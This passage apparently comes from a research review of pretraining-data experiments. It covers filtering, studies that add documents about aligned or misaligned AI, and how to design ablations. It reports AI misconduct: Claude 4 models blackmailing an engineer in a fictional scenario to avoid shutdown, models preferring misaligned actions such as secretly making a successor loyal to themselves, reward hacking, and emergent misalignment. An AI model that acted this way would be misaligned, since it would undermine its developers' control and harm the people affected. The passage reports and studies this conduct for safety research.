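### Why weaker refusals do not contradict these results

The experiments in this section mostly measured what a model knew, whereas those on safe-only training counted how often it complied with harmful requests. A model that readily answers dangerous questions with nonsense could rate as less safe on compliance but safer on knowledge.

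*Deep Ignorance* tested its distinction between knowledge and behaviour by attacking two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. After about 1,200 steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples, the filtered model and its variants were only slightly more resistant. They were much more vulnerable to attacks that put examples in the prompt. This fits the distinction, though the models were small and the harmful requests covered many subjects, some of which may need little expertise.

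Removing every explicit statement of a fact does not guarantee that a model will be ignorant of it. In Li, Tang and colleagues' world of invented drugs, a model worked out harmful answers from harmless statements. Ignorance also does not determine how a model will respond. In the medical refusal tests, that depended on the kind of filter. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no refusal training, so nobody has yet measured whether they would learn to refuse questions about biological threats. Developers who filter out a subject still need to test refusals separately.

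### What a small ablation would show

As with rare skills, a small ablation would understate the effect of filtering partly because a small model learns little even from the full corpus. Rathi and Radford tried to test their smaller models on the medical exams, but the unfiltered ones were too weak for a meaningful comparison. *Deep Ignorance* trained its baseline until it scored above 50 per cent on the original WMDP-Bio questions. One such run took about 15,600 H100-hours, or about $31,000 at the price used above.

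Measuring loss instead of accuracy solves this problem, but the measured benefit would still be too small. Suppose the loss on medical text falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ without filtering and as $bC^{-\beta}$ with it, where $C$ is the compute and $a$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}.$$

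Rathi and Radford found that the loss falls more slowly when the data is filtered, so $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$ and the slowdown grows with compute. If $\beta$ were half of $\alpha$, an ablation with a ten-thousandth of the target's compute would show a hundredth of the target's slowdown.

Experiments on small models can still rank some of the methods. Hiding tokens beat document filtering at every size Rathi and Radford tried, and suppression made relearning hardest at every size in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments. Rankings are less reliable when methods perform similarly. At 113 million parameters, filtering with RMU slightly outperformed token filtering, but from 224 million upwards token filtering did better.

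Attacks can become easier relative to pretraining length even as a method's advantage over other methods grows. With suppression, the number of tokens needed to relearn the removed knowledge rose fivefold between the smallest and largest models, but pretraining length rose ninefold, so the number fell from 0.017 to 0.010 per cent of the pretraining tokens. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that still larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that slip through a filter. Developers would therefore need to measure how many tokens relearning takes at several model sizes, using the same attack each time, before extrapolating to the target model.

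## Text about AI and the conduct of the trained model

A web corpus contains news reports, research papers and science fiction about AI, some of which describe systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. When developers later prompt the trained model to act as an AI assistant, it may draw on those descriptions to predict what the assistant would do, and behave in the same way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means conduct by a system that goes against its developers' intentions.

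The hypothesis follows from how base models work. They continue a text in whatever way fits the context, including when that context is "You are an AI assistant". Post-training teaches the model how to behave in the situations it covers, but elsewhere the model may behave according to what it learned from the pretraining corpus. A standard ablation cannot detect this because its benchmarks don't test what an AI system would do if it could gain from deceiving someone.

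### Four versions of a corpus

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Each model cost about $35,000. One arm used the ordinary corpus. For another arm, they removed documents that mentioned AI companies, technical terms such as "large language models" or fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and documents that combined a word like "robot" with a negative one like "kills". The filter removed about 9 per cent of the documents, which they replaced with repeats of other text.

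The other two arms added synthetic documents to the ordinary corpus:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 read articles and podcast transcripts about AI safety and wrote 2,671 questions. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own.
2. For each question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents include news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative.
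3. One arm received the aligned documents and the other the misaligned ones, at about 1 per cent of the tokens throughout pretraining and midtraining.

Claude also wrote 1,503 questions from a textbook on AI safety. The researchers generated no documents for these questions. To score a model, they asked it to choose between the two actions, using several wordings and both orders of the options. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. It includes extra arms in which the documents appeared only in midtraining, or only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic.

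| Corpus | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
| Aligned, final stage only | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |
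| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 37.9 |
| Misaligned, final stage only | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |

Adding aligned documents lowered the base model's rate from 45 to 9 per cent, a much larger change than removing text about AI. It helped just as much on the textbook questions. The same model wrote these new questions in the same format about similar risks, so they are not a new kind of test.

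### What remained after post-training

All the models received the same SFT and preference training. With no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message), the gap between the ordinary arm and the arm with aligned documents throughout was 22 points, down from 36 in the base models. Part of this drop comes from the difference in prompts, because the base models had been told they were an AI. When the post-trained models were told the same, they scored 41.0 and 12.4, a gap of 29 points.

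The rate for the aligned arm rose slightly during post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the safety examples mostly concerned misuse by users, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI.

Contrary to the simple hypothesis, the arm with misaligned documents throughout was less misaligned after post-training than the ordinary arm. One explanation, based on Li, Chen and colleagues' argument about toxic text, is that a model that has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when the misaligned documents came late, the models stayed more misaligned than the ordinary one. Nobody has explained why timing should reverse the result, and with one training run per arm, the difference may be partly due to chance.

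The differences persisted through benign fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. They did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly in many other areas. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure at 70 billion parameters, where about 200 million tokens of documents presenting reward hacking (cheating on a task to earn the reward) as compatible with good conduct did not prevent emergent misalignment.

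### How much of the baseline is guessing

With two options in both orders, a model that guesses, or always picks the first option, is misaligned 50 per cent of the time. The ordinary base model's 45 per cent is close to that, and it also had the strongest tendency of all the base models to favour one position. If a model guesses on a share $g$ of the questions and makes a misaligned choice at rate $m$ on the rest, its score is

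$$r = \frac{g}{2} + (1 - g)\,m.$$

A model that scores 44.7 per cent could be never guessing and preferring the misaligned action 44.7 per cent of the time, or it could be guessing on 80 per cent of the questions and choosing the misaligned action on only 24 per cent of the rest. A model that scores 9.2 per cent can be guessing on at most 18 per cent of the questions. The aligned documents may therefore have taught the model to tell the two actions apart as well as to prefer the better one.

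The arms that received misaligned documents late scored 67 and 74 per cent, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so those documents made the models favour the misaligned action.

### Natural text and synthetic documents

The synthetic documents were written to match the test, whereas ordinary web pages about AI are scattered and rarely describe an AI making such a choice. The fairest test of natural text about AI is the arm that removed it. This lowered the misalignment rate by 14 points in the base model but by only 4 after post-training, or by 10 when the prompt identified the model as an AI. The filter also removed neutral technical pages, so the effect may not come from stories about dangerous machines.

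Tice and colleagues also tried midtraining on public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as one for Huckleberry Finn, and on stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Neither worked nearly as well as the documents based on the test questions.

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to critics who warned that stories like the group's scenario about a dangerous AI might cause what they describe. It argues that post-training shapes a model's conduct much more than pretraining does, and that the difference will grow as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. It cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which training on documents saying that Claude often reward hacks made the model reward hack more. Those documents came in a separate stage after pretraining, which makes them more prominent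 than text in the middle of a corpus, and post-training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the effect.

Tice and colleagues partly address the point about prominence in their main experimental arms, where they spread the documents through all of pretraining. But they added about 5.5 billion tokens on a narrow set of choices, far more than any group of authors could contribute.

### Short questions and longer tasks

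A model that chooses an action in a two-option question may not take that action during a long task. Tice and colleagues could not check whether scores on such questions predict conduct, because their 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak for realistic tests with tools.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes such a check on a model similar in size to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents, a second on the same number of tokens of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then received SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, but no safety training.

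On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models came out in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. The two models trained on documents scored about the same on five of seven chat tests. The model trained on misaligned documents did better on one of the other two, and the model trained on aligned documents did better on the other, a blackmail scenario. Both matched or beat the model trained without documents on every chat test, which suggests that training on documents about alignment mattered more than which action the AI in them took. When the models carried out tasks, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly.

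This is the strongest evidence against extending the original result to realistic conduct. It comes from one model and one kind of document, which was added only after pretraining. OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

Anthropic reached a more favourable result with different documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. It concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of chat, so when the models had tools and could act on their own, they fell back on expectations from pretraining. The models misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

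They then trained the model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not resemble the test scenarios. They report that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as saying it believes the blackmail originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil. The experiments show that added stories can reduce blackmail, but they do not establish that the evil-AI text caused it, because the researchers did not pretrain a model without that text to see whether it would blackmail less.

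### Whether heavier post-training erases the difference

Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, and their comparison with other models suggests that fuller post-training might make the documents unnecessary. OLMo 3 7B, which had no such documents added, made misaligned choices on 15.2 per cent of the article questions with no system prompt, close to the 13.2 per cent of their best ordinary-corpus arm. OLMo 3 was also trained on a different corpus, so post-training may not account for all of its low score.

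In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues examined how easily later training overrides the effect of such documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained models on documents describing one motive or the other, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice.

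When the two motives conflicted, a model of about 110 billion parameters trained on text about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2 per cent) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter and repeated the fine-tuning. The resulting model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. Despite this change in conduct, it still described the charter accurately in conversation and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before.

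Replacing supervised examples with reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a 26-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning first, the charter documents' advantage over unrelated text fell from 34 points to 8. When a model reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

These results conflict with Anthropic's report that its gains lasted. The documents, models and later training all differed, so it is unclear which determines whether an effect lasts. Anthropic also intended its post-training to teach the same principles as its documents, whereas Baines and colleagues deliberately introduced conflicting examples. Even in Anthropic's case, chat data could have a larger effect than the documents with fewer tokens. A set of 3 million tokens, in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas, nearly eliminated misconduct on the company's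 tests.

### Benchmarks and model size

After post-training, the arm with aligned documents throughout averaged 45 per cent on seven standard benchmarks, and the arm with misaligned documents throughout averaged 46. Both scored 51 on MMLU. A developer could not have told from these scores that one made twice as many misaligned choices as the other. The ordinary arm averaged 49, so a developer choosing by benchmark scores would have picked the corpus without the aligned documents. The aligned arm scored 11 points lower than the ordinary arm on both ARC Easy and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and these two gaps made up most of the difference. Adding the aligned documents only at the end reduced the average loss to 2 points. Without repeated runs, it is hard to say how much of either loss the documents caused.

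Nobody has measured how the effect Tice and colleagues found changes with model size. The closest evidence comes from the trading-ship experiments, where documents had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any amount up to 50 million tokens. At 12 billion parameters, the same amount raised charter-following from 22 to 65 per cent. The smaller model could apply the charter, since it did so about 95 per cent of the time when the fine-tuning examples demonstrated it. Researchers who ran the ablation only on the smaller model would have wrongly concluded that the documents were useless.

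Four billion parameters may not be a general threshold. Baines and colleagues used invented rules and mostly one run per setting, while Tice and colleagues saw large effects at 6.9 billion parameters with more documents that closely matched the test. The final-stage arm also suggests a cheap test for a model of that size. Training on 1 billion tokens takes about 0.2 per cent of the full run, or less than $100 at the paper's prices, and writing the synthetic half would cost about $250. The test works only for text that developers plan to add. To measure the effect of AI stories already in a corpus, they would have to pretrain another model without those stories.

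## Adding fine-tuning and safety tests to data experiments

Many of the effects described so far appear only in tests that an ordinary ablation leaves out. Developers could fine-tune every arm and run those tests, but this would be unnecessary if the base models' scores already predicted the results. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas et al., 2026) examined how well base models' scores predict their scores after fine-tuning on ordinary benchmarks.

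### Whether base scores predict fine-tuned scores

Fan and colleagues built nine corpora by combining three sources of web text (RefinedWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM) with three proportions. Web text made up 65, 45 or 25 per cent of each corpus, and code and reference works made up the rest. They pretrained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on each corpus, then fine-tuned all 18 on the same public instruction data. (The paper gives pretraining lengths of 12 and 52 billion tokens, but its listed settings imply about 210 billion.)

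For each of 20 benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between the nine scores before and after SFT. A value near 1 means that the corpora that produced the best base models also produced the best fine-tuned models. The average correlation was 0.49 at 240 million parameters and 0.59 at 1 billion, but it varied widely between benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the range of values that are plausible given nine pairs of scores.

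| Benchmark | Task | 240 million | 1 billion | 95 per cent interval at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | choose the likeliest continuation | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| ARC Easy | answer school science questions | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| WinoGrande | work out what a pronoun refers to | −0.31 | 0.32 | −0.44 to 0.81 |
| MNLI | judge whether one sentence follows from another | −0.34 | 0.53 | −0.21 to 0.88 |
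| WiC | judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | −0.07 | −0.43 | −0.85 to 0.33 |

The intervals come from the standard formula for a correlation $r$ over $n$ pairs,

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

A correlation of 0.59 over nine corpora has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.12 to 0.90, so it is compatible with no relationship or a very close one. The apparent improvement on WinoGrande and MNLI in the larger models may also be due to chance. The average over 20 benchmarks is more reliable than any single value, but less reliable than an average over 20 independent experiments, because all the scores come from the same models.

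Noise also pulls correlations towards zero. If noise accounts for half of the variation in scores at each stage, even a perfect underlying relationship would appear as a correlation of about 0.5. The problem is worst on tests that the models can barely do. After SFT, the 1-billion-parameter models averaged 43 to 44 per cent on the four tests of inference, where random guessing gives about 42. A weak correlation on such tests may mean only that the models could not do the task.

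HellaSwag scores fell steeply as the share of code rose, so the corpora were easy to rank at both stages. Two similar filters applied to the same web text would probably produce much closer scores, and noise could more easily reverse their order.

### Educational filtering and calibration

FineWeb-Edu keeps web pages that a classifier rates as educational. Compared with the RefinedWeb corpora, it raised the base models' average science score by 2.1 points at 240 million parameters and 2.5 at 1 billion. On the inference tests, accuracy rose by 5.0 points in the smaller models but fell by 4.4 in the larger ones.

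Fan and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For each benchmark, they averaged the probability that a model gave to its chosen answers, then correlated these averages with accuracy across benchmarks. For the smaller base models on inference, this correlation was 0.68 with RefinedWeb and −0.12 with FineWeb-Edu. The educational text made these models more accurate, but they were no longer more confident on the benchmarks where they did better. At 1 billion parameters, the correlation rose slightly, from −0.26 with RefinedWeb to −0.10 with FineWeb-Edu.

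The paper concludes that developers should test data choices at several model sizes, which is sensible advice, but the reversal is uncertain. Each calibration value for inference is a correlation across only four benchmarks, one of which has 56 questions. The RefinedWeb corpora also took their code from a different collection, so the filter was not the only difference. The paper's text says the reversal persisted in a weaker form after SFT, but its table shows the larger FineWeb-Edu models 0.9 points ahead on inference. Correlation also doesn't detect constant overconfidence, since a model 30 points too confident on every benchmark could still have a perfect correlation.

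Base models' scores on common-sense and science questions often seem good enough to predict their scores on the same questions after SFT. Fan and colleagues did not test safety, code generation or long inputs, and they used only one instruction dataset.

### Differences that appear after a second stage

Testing after SFT may still be too early. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a single source, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All the copies then received the same SFT, which included refusal examples, and the same preference training.

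After supervised fine-tuning, the web-text and safety-text models scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. Preference training then lowered the refusal rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, by 32.2 points for the web-text model and 24.0 points for the safety-text model. A similar gap appeared when preference training was replaced with reinforcement learning on finding greatest common divisors, although both models learned that task equally well.

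The 8.2-point difference had a standard deviation of 0.9 across three seeds. Those runs repeated SFT, preference training and evaluation, but not the training on the 500 million tokens before them, so the difference might vary more if that training were repeated too. The protection also required the safety text to come last, and it almost disappeared when the amount of added text was tiny compared with earlier training. A developer who stopped testing after SFT would not have detected the difference between the two models.

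### An extended experiment, step by step

Suppose developers want to know whether to remove web pages that a classifier rates as harmful. An ablation that covers the later effects could go as follows:

1. Before training, the developers write down which tests they will run and how large a loss on each they would accept.
2. They prepare three arms: the full corpus, the filtered corpus, and a control from which they remove the same number of harmless tokens. They shrink all three so that the models repeat the text as often as the target model will.
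3. They insert the same test passages into every arm, with different numbers of copies, and pretrain several models per arm with different seeds.
4. They run the usual benchmarks on the base models. They also test how well the models recognize harmful text and whether they recite the inserted passages.
5. They apply one post-training recipe to every model and save a copy after each stage.
6. They test each saved copy for refusal of harmful requests and for over-refusal. When a model complies with a harmful request, they check whether its answer is correct.
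7. They fine-tune one copy of each finished model on harmless data, such as school mathematics, and repeat the refusal tests.
8. They train another copy on the removed subject and record how many tokens it needs to match the full-corpus model.
9. They compare the results with the limits they set in the first step.

The control arm separates the effect of removing harmful text from the effect of removing text in general. Using separate copies in steps 7 and 8 prevents one test from affecting the other.

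A fixed recipe should use the same post-training data and number of steps for every arm. The learning rate can differ between arms, since different models may suit different rates. Developers can choose each rate from a short list by measuring loss on held-out instruction data. They should not use the safety scores for this, because the safety tests would then influence the training they are meant to evaluate.

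Simple scoring methods can work for some of these tests. Lu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 300 characters. This method agreed with a trained classifier on 97 to 99 per cent of answers. Developers should repeat this comparison for their own models, because a model can open with an apology and then comply.

### What the extra tests cost

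By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes

$$6 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{11} = 6 \times 10^{20}$$

operations. SFT on 500 million tokens adds $3 \times 10^{18}$, or 0.5 per cent. At the speed and price of the *Edu-QuRating* run described earlier, pretraining would cost about $1,700 and SFT less than $10.

*It's All Training* (2026) reports a similar proportion of added compute for a data ablation whose results could be measured only after post-training. Two 600-million-parameter models trained on web text gave no valid answers to multiple-choice questions as base models. Fine-tuning them on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 practice questions enabled them to give valid answers and added about 0.2 per cent to the compute.

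Noise is more expensive to deal with, because developers have to repeat pretraining to reduce it. Let $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ be the standard deviation between pretraining runs and $\sigma_{\text{post}}$ the standard deviation between fine-tuning runs on the same base model. With $k$ pretraining runs per arm and $m$ fine-tuning runs on each, the standard error of the difference between two arms is

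$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}\left(\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{post}}^2}{m}\right)}.$$

The table assumes that both standard deviations are 2 percentage points, the largest DataDecide found between runs at this size on ordinary benchmarks. Refusal rates may vary more.

| Pretraining runs per arm | Fine-tuning runs per base model | Standard error (points) | Cost of two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
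| 1 | 1 | 4.0 | $3,400 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.0 | $3,600 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.3 | $10,300 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | $10,400 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | $17,300 |

Repeating only the fine-tuning takes little compute, but it can't reduce the error below about 2.8 points here, because the variation between pretraining runs remains. Three runs of each kind would usually detect a difference of 6 points but often miss one of 3. The control arm increases the compute needed by half.

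Using more test requests makes comparisons between models more precise. If two models each comply with about 30 per cent of 300 harmful requests, the 95 per cent interval for the difference extends about 7 percentage points either way, counting only the error from the limited number of requests. With 3,000 requests, it extends about 2 points. Running small models on several thousand requests takes little compute, so most of the work is writing suitable requests and checking the scoring.

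Testing costs more for large models that reason at length. Ettinger and colleagues compared four SFT learning rates for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, running each on 256 processors for 36 hours. Evaluating, merging and confirming the results took about another 12 hours. At $2 per processor-hour, the training alone would cost about $74,000, so developers have good reason to run the full set of tests on small models first.

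### Rules for conflicting results

The outcomes will often conflict. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, the strictest toxicity filter halved toxic output but also made the models worse at recognizing toxicity. A single weighted score would hide this tradeoff, and the right weights depend on the product. A company building a moderation tool may put recognition first, while one building a public chatbot may care more about reducing toxic output.

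Setting a limit for each outcome makes the choice explicit. The whole uncertainty interval should fall within the limit, not just the measured value. Suppose the developers will accept a 3-point loss in recognition and measure a loss of 1 point with a standard error of 1.9. The 95 per cent interval runs from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.7. The measured loss is not statistically significant, but the interval includes losses of more than 3 points, so the developers would need more runs before they could say that the filter had met the limit.

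Several tests also produce more false alarms. With six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26.$$

Developers can use a stricter level for each test, or repeat the experiment with new seeds when only one outcome looks bad.

Developers need a rule that considers refusal and over-refusal together, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect refusal score. Suppose one arm of the experiment refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and 20 per cent of harmless ones, and another refuses 85 per cent of harmful requests and 5 per cent of harmless ones. Neither arm is better on both measures. The developers could adjust the post-training until both arms refuse the same share of harmless requests, then compare the share of harmful requests each refuses.

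### Dependence on the post-training recipe

A corpus may look good with one post-training recipe and bad with another. In experiments by Li, Tang and colleagues, for example, safety judgments in the corpus protected the finished model only when post-training also used them.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) compared copies of the same base models after SFT on two different sets of conversations. The longer the models had been pretrained, the more their behaviour depended on which set they received. A target model usually trains on far more tokens than its proxies, so a small ablation might understate how much the fine-tuning recipe matters.

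A recipe can also favour the kind of model its developers designed it for. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) applied part of the Olmo 3 recipe to a base model with a different architecture and reported difficulties in adapting it. A recipe tuned on last year's corpus may similarly suit that corpus better than a new one. Since fine-tuning takes little compute at this scale, developers can run two very different recipes on every arm. If the two recipes rank the corpora differently, developers have to choose the corpus and the recipe together.

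### Tests that are too hard for small models

When Reflection AI tested changes to its pretraining, it found little useful signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters. Fine-tuning does not always help. In *It's All Training*, both web-text models stayed at chance on MMLU even after post-training that included practice questions in the same format.

Finer measures can extend the range of some tests. For small-scale decisions about Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues gave the model a question with a reference answer and measured

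$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{answer})}{\text{length of the answer in bytes}}.$$

If the answer is 20 bytes long, a model that gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 0.5, and one that gives it 1 in 256 scores 0.4. The second model is better by this measure, although both would rarely produce the answer. Ettinger and colleagues chose the measures by examining 25 small models and 70 publicly released ones to see where each test begins to distinguish between models.

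A similar measure might work for refusals, by comparing the probability a model assigns to a reference refusal with the probability it assigns to a helpful answer. Developers would first have to check that the measure predicts what models do when they write freely, since several refusals may be equally good.

Even when a small model can do a safety test, its score may not carry over to a larger one. When Reflection AI used a 501-billion-parameter model instead of a 100-billion-parameter one to teach safe behaviour, and kept the safety training the same, wrongful refusals fell by 48.7 per cent. A small ablation may therefore exaggerate wrongful refusals in every arm. The difference between the arms could still be informative, but developers would need to test at least two model sizes to see whether it shrinks in larger models.

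### Four ways a cheap experiment can mislead

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, describe these problems in terms borrowed from the social sciences. They define the quantity of interest as

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi],$$

where $\psi$ is the target model's training recipe, $a$ is a change to it and $y$ is the outcome with or without the change. Measuring this directly would require training the target model both ways, which is usually too expensive. Cheaper experiments depend on assumptions that can fail in four ways:

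- Statistical validity fails if the result is mostly noise.
- Internal validity fails if something other than the change caused the result.
- External validity fails if the effect is real in the experiment but does not hold for the target model.
- Construct validity fails if the experiment changes or measures something other than what the researchers had in mind.

In the extended experiment, repeated seeds help distinguish real effects from noise, and a matched control helps rule out false causes. The experiment's main weakness is external validity. Checking whether a result holds at a larger size requires training a larger model because, as König and colleagues stress, small models alone cannot show this.

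Researchers sometimes save money by fine-tuning a finished model on the text of interest instead of adding that text to the pretraining corpus. This threatens construct validity, because the experiment may not measure the effect of pretraining on the text. König and colleagues cite evidence that a model leaks more private text after several passes of fine-tuning on it than after a single pass early in pretraining. The extended experiment still changes the pretraining corpus and adds fine-tuning afterward.

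Comparing existing models avoids training new ones, but it makes the cause of a better score hard to identify. Newer models differ from older ones in both architecture and data, and their developers may have chosen the data with current benchmarks in mind.

### Several experiments in one training run

Developers can do less pretraining by putting several experiments into one run, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did with ten. The method suits changes whose effects can be measured separately. For example, developers can insert one set of documents to teach the model facts about an invented person and another to test whether it recites a passage. The passages inserted in step 3 above work the same way.

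Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies of memorization, benchmark contamination, forgetting and data poisoning, and reproduced their main findings. In another experiment, every 1,000 training steps, an algorithm measured the probability the model assigned to some invented facts, then adjusted how often those facts appeared in later training text. By the end, the model answered 25 per cent of related questions correctly. A further experiment replaced 0.09 per cent of the corpus with arithmetic word problems, which improved the model's performance on such problems, including some that needed more steps to solve than any in its training data.

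The experiments all change the same parameters, so one may affect another's result. König and colleagues, who include Bordt and Pawelczyk, regard this as the method's main threat to internal validity and say researchers have paid it little attention. Bordt and Pawelczyk developed a way to check for such interactions before a full run by continuing to pretrain an existing model. They found negligible interactions among their ten experiments, though the procedure did detect known links between some benchmarks.

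If a filter may change how the whole model behaves, this method cannot replace separate training runs with and without the filter. A model has only one refusal rate at a given stage, so a single run cannot show what that rate would have been with a different corpus.

### What developers disclose

Model reports describe how pretraining data was selected in much more detail than they did a few years ago, but the tests they describe for individual data choices still rely heavily on base models. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues grouped benchmarks by ability so that a decision about code, for example, would not depend on one test. They ran small experiments with models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on up to 100 billion tokens. They also held back some benchmarks until the model was ready for release, which guards against choosing data that happens to suit the tests. To compare candidate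 mixtures for midtraining, they fine-tuned models.

Reflection AI tests each pretraining change on a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. It trains all of them on the same number of tokens per active parameter and measures compute efficiency:

$$\text{CE} = \frac{\text{compute the baseline would need to reach the same loss}}{\text{compute used with the change}}.$$

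A value of 1.10 means the baseline would need 10 per cent more compute to reach the same validation loss. Reflection AI treats differences of less than 5 per cent as noise. It accepts a change if the gain is reliable across model sizes and the change does not harm training stability or downstream scores.

This procedure also showed that the best quality cutoff for web text depends on scale. Reflection AI divided its English web text into 20 quality tiers with equal numbers of tokens. The smallest models in the test did best with the top three tiers and the largest with the top six. The team kept the top nine for the target model because it would train for much longer than any of the test models.

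According to the report, the team also periodically combined many proposed changes, trained the next-largest model, and examined how the new recipe affected midtraining and post-training. This can reveal a problem before the final run, but not which data choice caused it. For midtraining, the team tested each new source separately by mixing it in equal parts with the previous mixture.

On Reflection AI's tests, the finished model refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. The company both filtered harmful content from the corpus and gave the model extensive safety training, so these figures do not show what the filter contributed. To show that, the company would have to give the same safety training to a model trained on filtered data and one trained on unfiltered data, and publish the results for both.
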